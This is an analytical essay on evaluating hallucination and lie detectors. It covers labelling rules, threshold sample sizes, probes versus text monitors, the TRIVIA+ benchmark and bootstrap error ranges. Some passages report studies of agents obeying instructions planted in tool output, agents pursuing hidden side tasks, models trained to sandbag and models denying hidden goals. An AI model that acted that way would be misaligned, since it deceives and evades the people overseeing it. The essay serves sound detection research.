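To test a labelling rule, an evaluator should keep the answers and detector scores fixed and change only the labels. *Does the Ranking Hold?* compares results across two benchmarks, so the questions and answers change too. Four detectors scored 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA. The paper attributes the drop to the TruthfulQA labelling rule, which compares each answer's words with the benchmark's multiple-choice options. The rule is probably faulty, because it marked about 60 percent of answers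 correct when models of this size normally get less than 30 percent right. But TruthfulQA also invites misconceptions that a model may repeat in every sample, so sampling detectors might have done badly even with perfect labels.

An evaluator with two sets of labels for the same answers can rank the detectors under each set and report the rank correlation. Human checks help only if the checkers apply the right definition of a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues point out that people who treat every detail missing from the reference as a hallucination can agree with each other without measuring factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues also found that changing the definition in an LLM judge's prompt improved its agreement with human labels, while reorganising the prompt and keeping the definition did not detectably improve it.

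An evaluator needs at least 59 innocent examples to set a threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m innocent examples. The true false positive rate exceeds 5 percent only if all m examples come from the lower 95 percent of innocent scores, which has probability 0.95^m. That probability first falls below 5 percent at m = 59, where it is 0.0485. Limiting the false positive rate to 1 percent with the same confidence takes 299 examples.

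The innocent examples used to set a threshold must be independent, and they must be the units that trigger alarms. The Apollo probe's released code uses single tokens instead. Even a threshold that meets both requirements can be useless. Gao tested a monitor on an AI agent that had read malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would obey, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. In another test, Gao set no threshold because only 23 independent innocent examples were available, and a 10 percent limit on false alarms needs 29.

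Cooney and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence that a model holds a belief: what it says or does in other situations, what its hidden states indicate, and how its training or prompt gave it the belief. They surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family was trained to underperform on purpose, and its creators wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

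Checking what a model believes can change the belief. Cooney and colleagues consider it fairly safe to start a model's reply with "The answer is", but not to supply part of the answer. An evaluator should report results separately for each kind of evidence, because each kind may select lies that suit a particular detector, as filtering by reasoning favoured the judge.

### What hidden states add to the text

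A comparison between a probe and a text-based monitor should measure what access to hidden states adds. Gao points out that a model computes its hidden states from its input, so for a fixed model they contain no information about the label beyond what is in the complete input. In theory, an ideal reader of that input would do at least as well as any probe. This limit does not apply when the text is the same but the models differ, as with the two model organisms that gave identical denials.

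Real text-based monitors fall short of an ideal reader, so the measured gain depends heavily on which one the evaluator chooses. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) predicts which attempts by an AI agent will fail, so that an operator can stop them early. It changed only the scoring method and kept the rest of the system fixed. In one setting, a probe saved 41.6 percent and simple features of the agent's behaviour saved 9.9 percent. In another, the figures were 42.2 and 24.8 percent. Adding the features to the probe did not increase the savings.

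The gap was much smaller when probes were compared with a capable language model. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether monitors could spot the steps in which an agent pursued a hidden side task. Their best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, and the best monitors that read the agent's actions had 0.977 and 0.976. Those monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt. If the system prompt contained the instruction to pursue the side task, the hidden states could reflect it, and part of the probes' small lead would come from this extra input. However, the probes took much less compute to run.

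*Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares the probability a model gives to "yes" when judging an answer with a probe trained on the same model's internal activations at that point. When people could review only 5 percent of the answers, the probe helped them catch more errors than the probability did in all six tests on familiar data. But the probe's AUROC fell every time it was transferred to another dataset.

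The probe in that comparison was trained on labels but the judge's probability was not, so a fair test of whether internal access helps would include a text classifier trained on the same labels and given the same input. Gao compares this type of test with work by Parrack and colleagues on "black-to-white performance boosts", the gain from adding internal access to a text-only monitor. In Gao's experiments, hidden states substantially improved detection at low false positive rates in two of four settings. In those two settings, monitors that combined hidden states with observable information caught 64 and 72 percent of positives at a threshold set for a 5 percent false positive rate.

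### Seven requirements for a hallucination benchmark

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, list seven properties that a benchmark should have:

1. Hallucinations that models produced naturally, without instructions to hallucinate.
2. Test labels that people have verified.
3. Useful tasks with long source texts, which are hard to label.
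4. Training labels with realistic errors.
5. Both claims that contradict the source and claims it does not support.
6. Answers from several models.
7. Questions from several domains.

None of the 23 existing benchmarks they examined has all seven. They consider the first two essential, and HaluEval has neither. RAGTruth lacks only the fourth.

Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, is meant to have all seven. It contains 3,224 answers from three models to questions with source texts averaging 9,300 characters. Up to six people labelled each sentence, and an answer counts as a hallucination if any of its sentences does. Labelling was difficult, and individual annotators were right about 77 percent of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89 percent of the time. To find more hallucinations, the researchers kept only questions for which one model's answer shared few words with the reference. This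 could have skewed the sample, but the detectors' AUROCs differed by at most 0.05 between answers with more overlap and those with less.

They also tested what happens when test labels contain errors. One set of labels came from a language model, and another from flipping 15 percent of the correct labels at random. The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector | HaluEval | TRIVIA+ | TRIVIA+, labels from a language model | TRIVIA+, random flips |
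|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.869 | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| LLM judge, optimised prompt | 0.843 | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| LLM judge, with examples | 0.828 | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.694 | not tested | 0.609 |

The rankings on HaluEval and TRIVIA+ are nearly opposite, with a Kendall correlation of −0.8. The order on TRIVIA+ is uncertain because all five scores are within 0.031 of each other, but the fine-tuned model clearly no longer leads. With labels from a language model, the F1 of the judge with examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929, presumably because the judge and the labels shared errors. Only 74.9 percent of those labels were correct, so an evaluator who relied on them would have mistaken a mediocre detector for an excellent one.

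Errors in training labels did less damage. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the type of error. Random flips gave the lowest score, although Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that errors that depend on the item are the harmful kind.

The seven requirements cover the data but not what each detector receives. In the accompanying tests, SelfCheckGPT took its extra samples from the model that had written the answer, either GPT-4-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A benchmark can therefore meet every requirement and still be used in a comparison that favours one family of detectors.

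### A crossed experiment

Comparing formats directly requires using the same model and the same questions in each format, with at least two detectors. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 questions and uses half for training and half for testing. In the supplied format, each question comes with a true answer and a false answer that the tested model did not write. In the self-written format, the tested model answers each question once and a grader marks the answer.

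The evaluator trains one probe per format, using equal numbers of labelled answers. For the sampling detector, the model also answers each test question ten more times, and the same ten samples serve both formats. If P is the probe's AUROC and S is the sampling detector's, then:

format effect = (P − S in the supplied format) − (P − S in the self-written format)

A positive value means the supplied format favours the probe, and zero means the probe's lead is the same in both formats. All the AUROCs in this table are invented.

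| Detector | Supplied answers | Self-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Share of samples that disagree with the answer | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The probe leads semantic entropy by 0.40 on supplied answers and trails it by 0.02 on self-written ones, so the format effect is 0.40 − (−0.02) = 0.42. The probe leads the disagreement detector by 0.08 on supplied answers and trails it by 0.01 on self-written ones, so that effect is 0.09. Letting the sampling detector use the answer therefore removes 0.33 of the 0.42. The word-count classifier does 0.08 better on supplied answers than on self-written ones, so wording that reveals the label could explain much of the remaining 0.09.

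These formats differ in who wrote the answer and in whether each question has both a true and a false answer. A third condition can separate these two differences. The evaluator samples many answers from the tested model, finds the questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and keeps one correct and one incorrect answer to each. These answers are self-written but paired, so a score based only on the question again has an expected AUROC of 0.5. This condition leaves out errors that the model makes every time, so it can't replace the ordinary self-written format.

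Hussain and Kantarcioglu came close to this experiment by testing their probe on both kinds of HaluEval answers, but they report no sampling detector on the live ones, so the format effect can't be calculated from their results. One weakness of the measure is that AUROC cannot exceed 1, so if one format is very easy, both detectors score near the maximum and the lead shrinks for that reason alone.

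### Bootstrapping over prompts

A format effect needs an error range. The bootstrap estimates one by repeatedly resampling the test data:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500 test questions, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For every question drawn, include both supplied answers, the self-written answer and all the detectors' scores.
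3. Recompute the AUROCs and the format effect.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

Resampling single answers would break up the pairs and treat two answers to the same question as independent. Using the same resample for every detector also matters, because the same questions tend to be hard for different detectors. Suppose two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.03. The standard error of their difference would be 0.042 if they were independent, but 0.019 if their correlation were 0.8. Two detectors can therefore have overlapping error ranges and still differ reliably.

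*Does the Ranking Hold?* has too few correct answers to establish that detectors are tied or that their ranking reverses. It treats overlapping ranges as evidence of a tie, and it reports that the ranking of four detectors reverses between two small models, with a Kendall correlation of −0.67. One model answered only 12 of 200 questions correctly and the other only 5. The range for semantic entropy on the first model runs from 0.499 to 0.859.

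This bootstrap accounts only for the choice of test questions. Retraining the probe on several random splits would show how much its score depends on the training data. Neither procedure indicates how the detectors would do on a new dataset.

### When two rankings are both right

One objection to this approach is that some formats favor one family of detectors because the uses they represent favor it too. For example, a newsroom that checks statements in press releases is judging supplied answers, while a search assistant that warns users about its own replies is judging answers it wrote itself. Aiersilan writes that probes and sampling detectors "answer different questions" when the benchmark supplies the answers.

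The objection is partly right. Semantic entropy can't distinguish between two press releases that answer the same question differently, so its failure on supplied answers matters to the newsroom. The search assistant can benefit from recognising hard questions, which tests with paired answers don't measure. With the invented figures, the newsroom should choose the probe, while the assistant's developers could choose between the probe and semantic entropy on cost. The probe's average lead over semantic entropy is 0.19, but this doesn't reflect its lead in either use.

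But a feature of the format is defensible only if the intended use shares it. False press releases are not reliably longer than true ones, ChatGPT did not write all of them, and they don't arrive in matched pairs with true ones. If false statements are more common on some topics than others, even a score based only on the question has some value to the newsroom.

Lie detection doesn't fit neatly into either format. When an auditor reads a model's denial of a hidden goal, the model wrote the answer itself, but that answer is already fixed, and new samples may repeat the denial. The best detector also depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. Cooney and colleagues point out that a detector of general misbehaviour can still help auditors find harmful behaviour. Such a detector could rank first for that purpose and still be useless for making confident claims about what a model believes.
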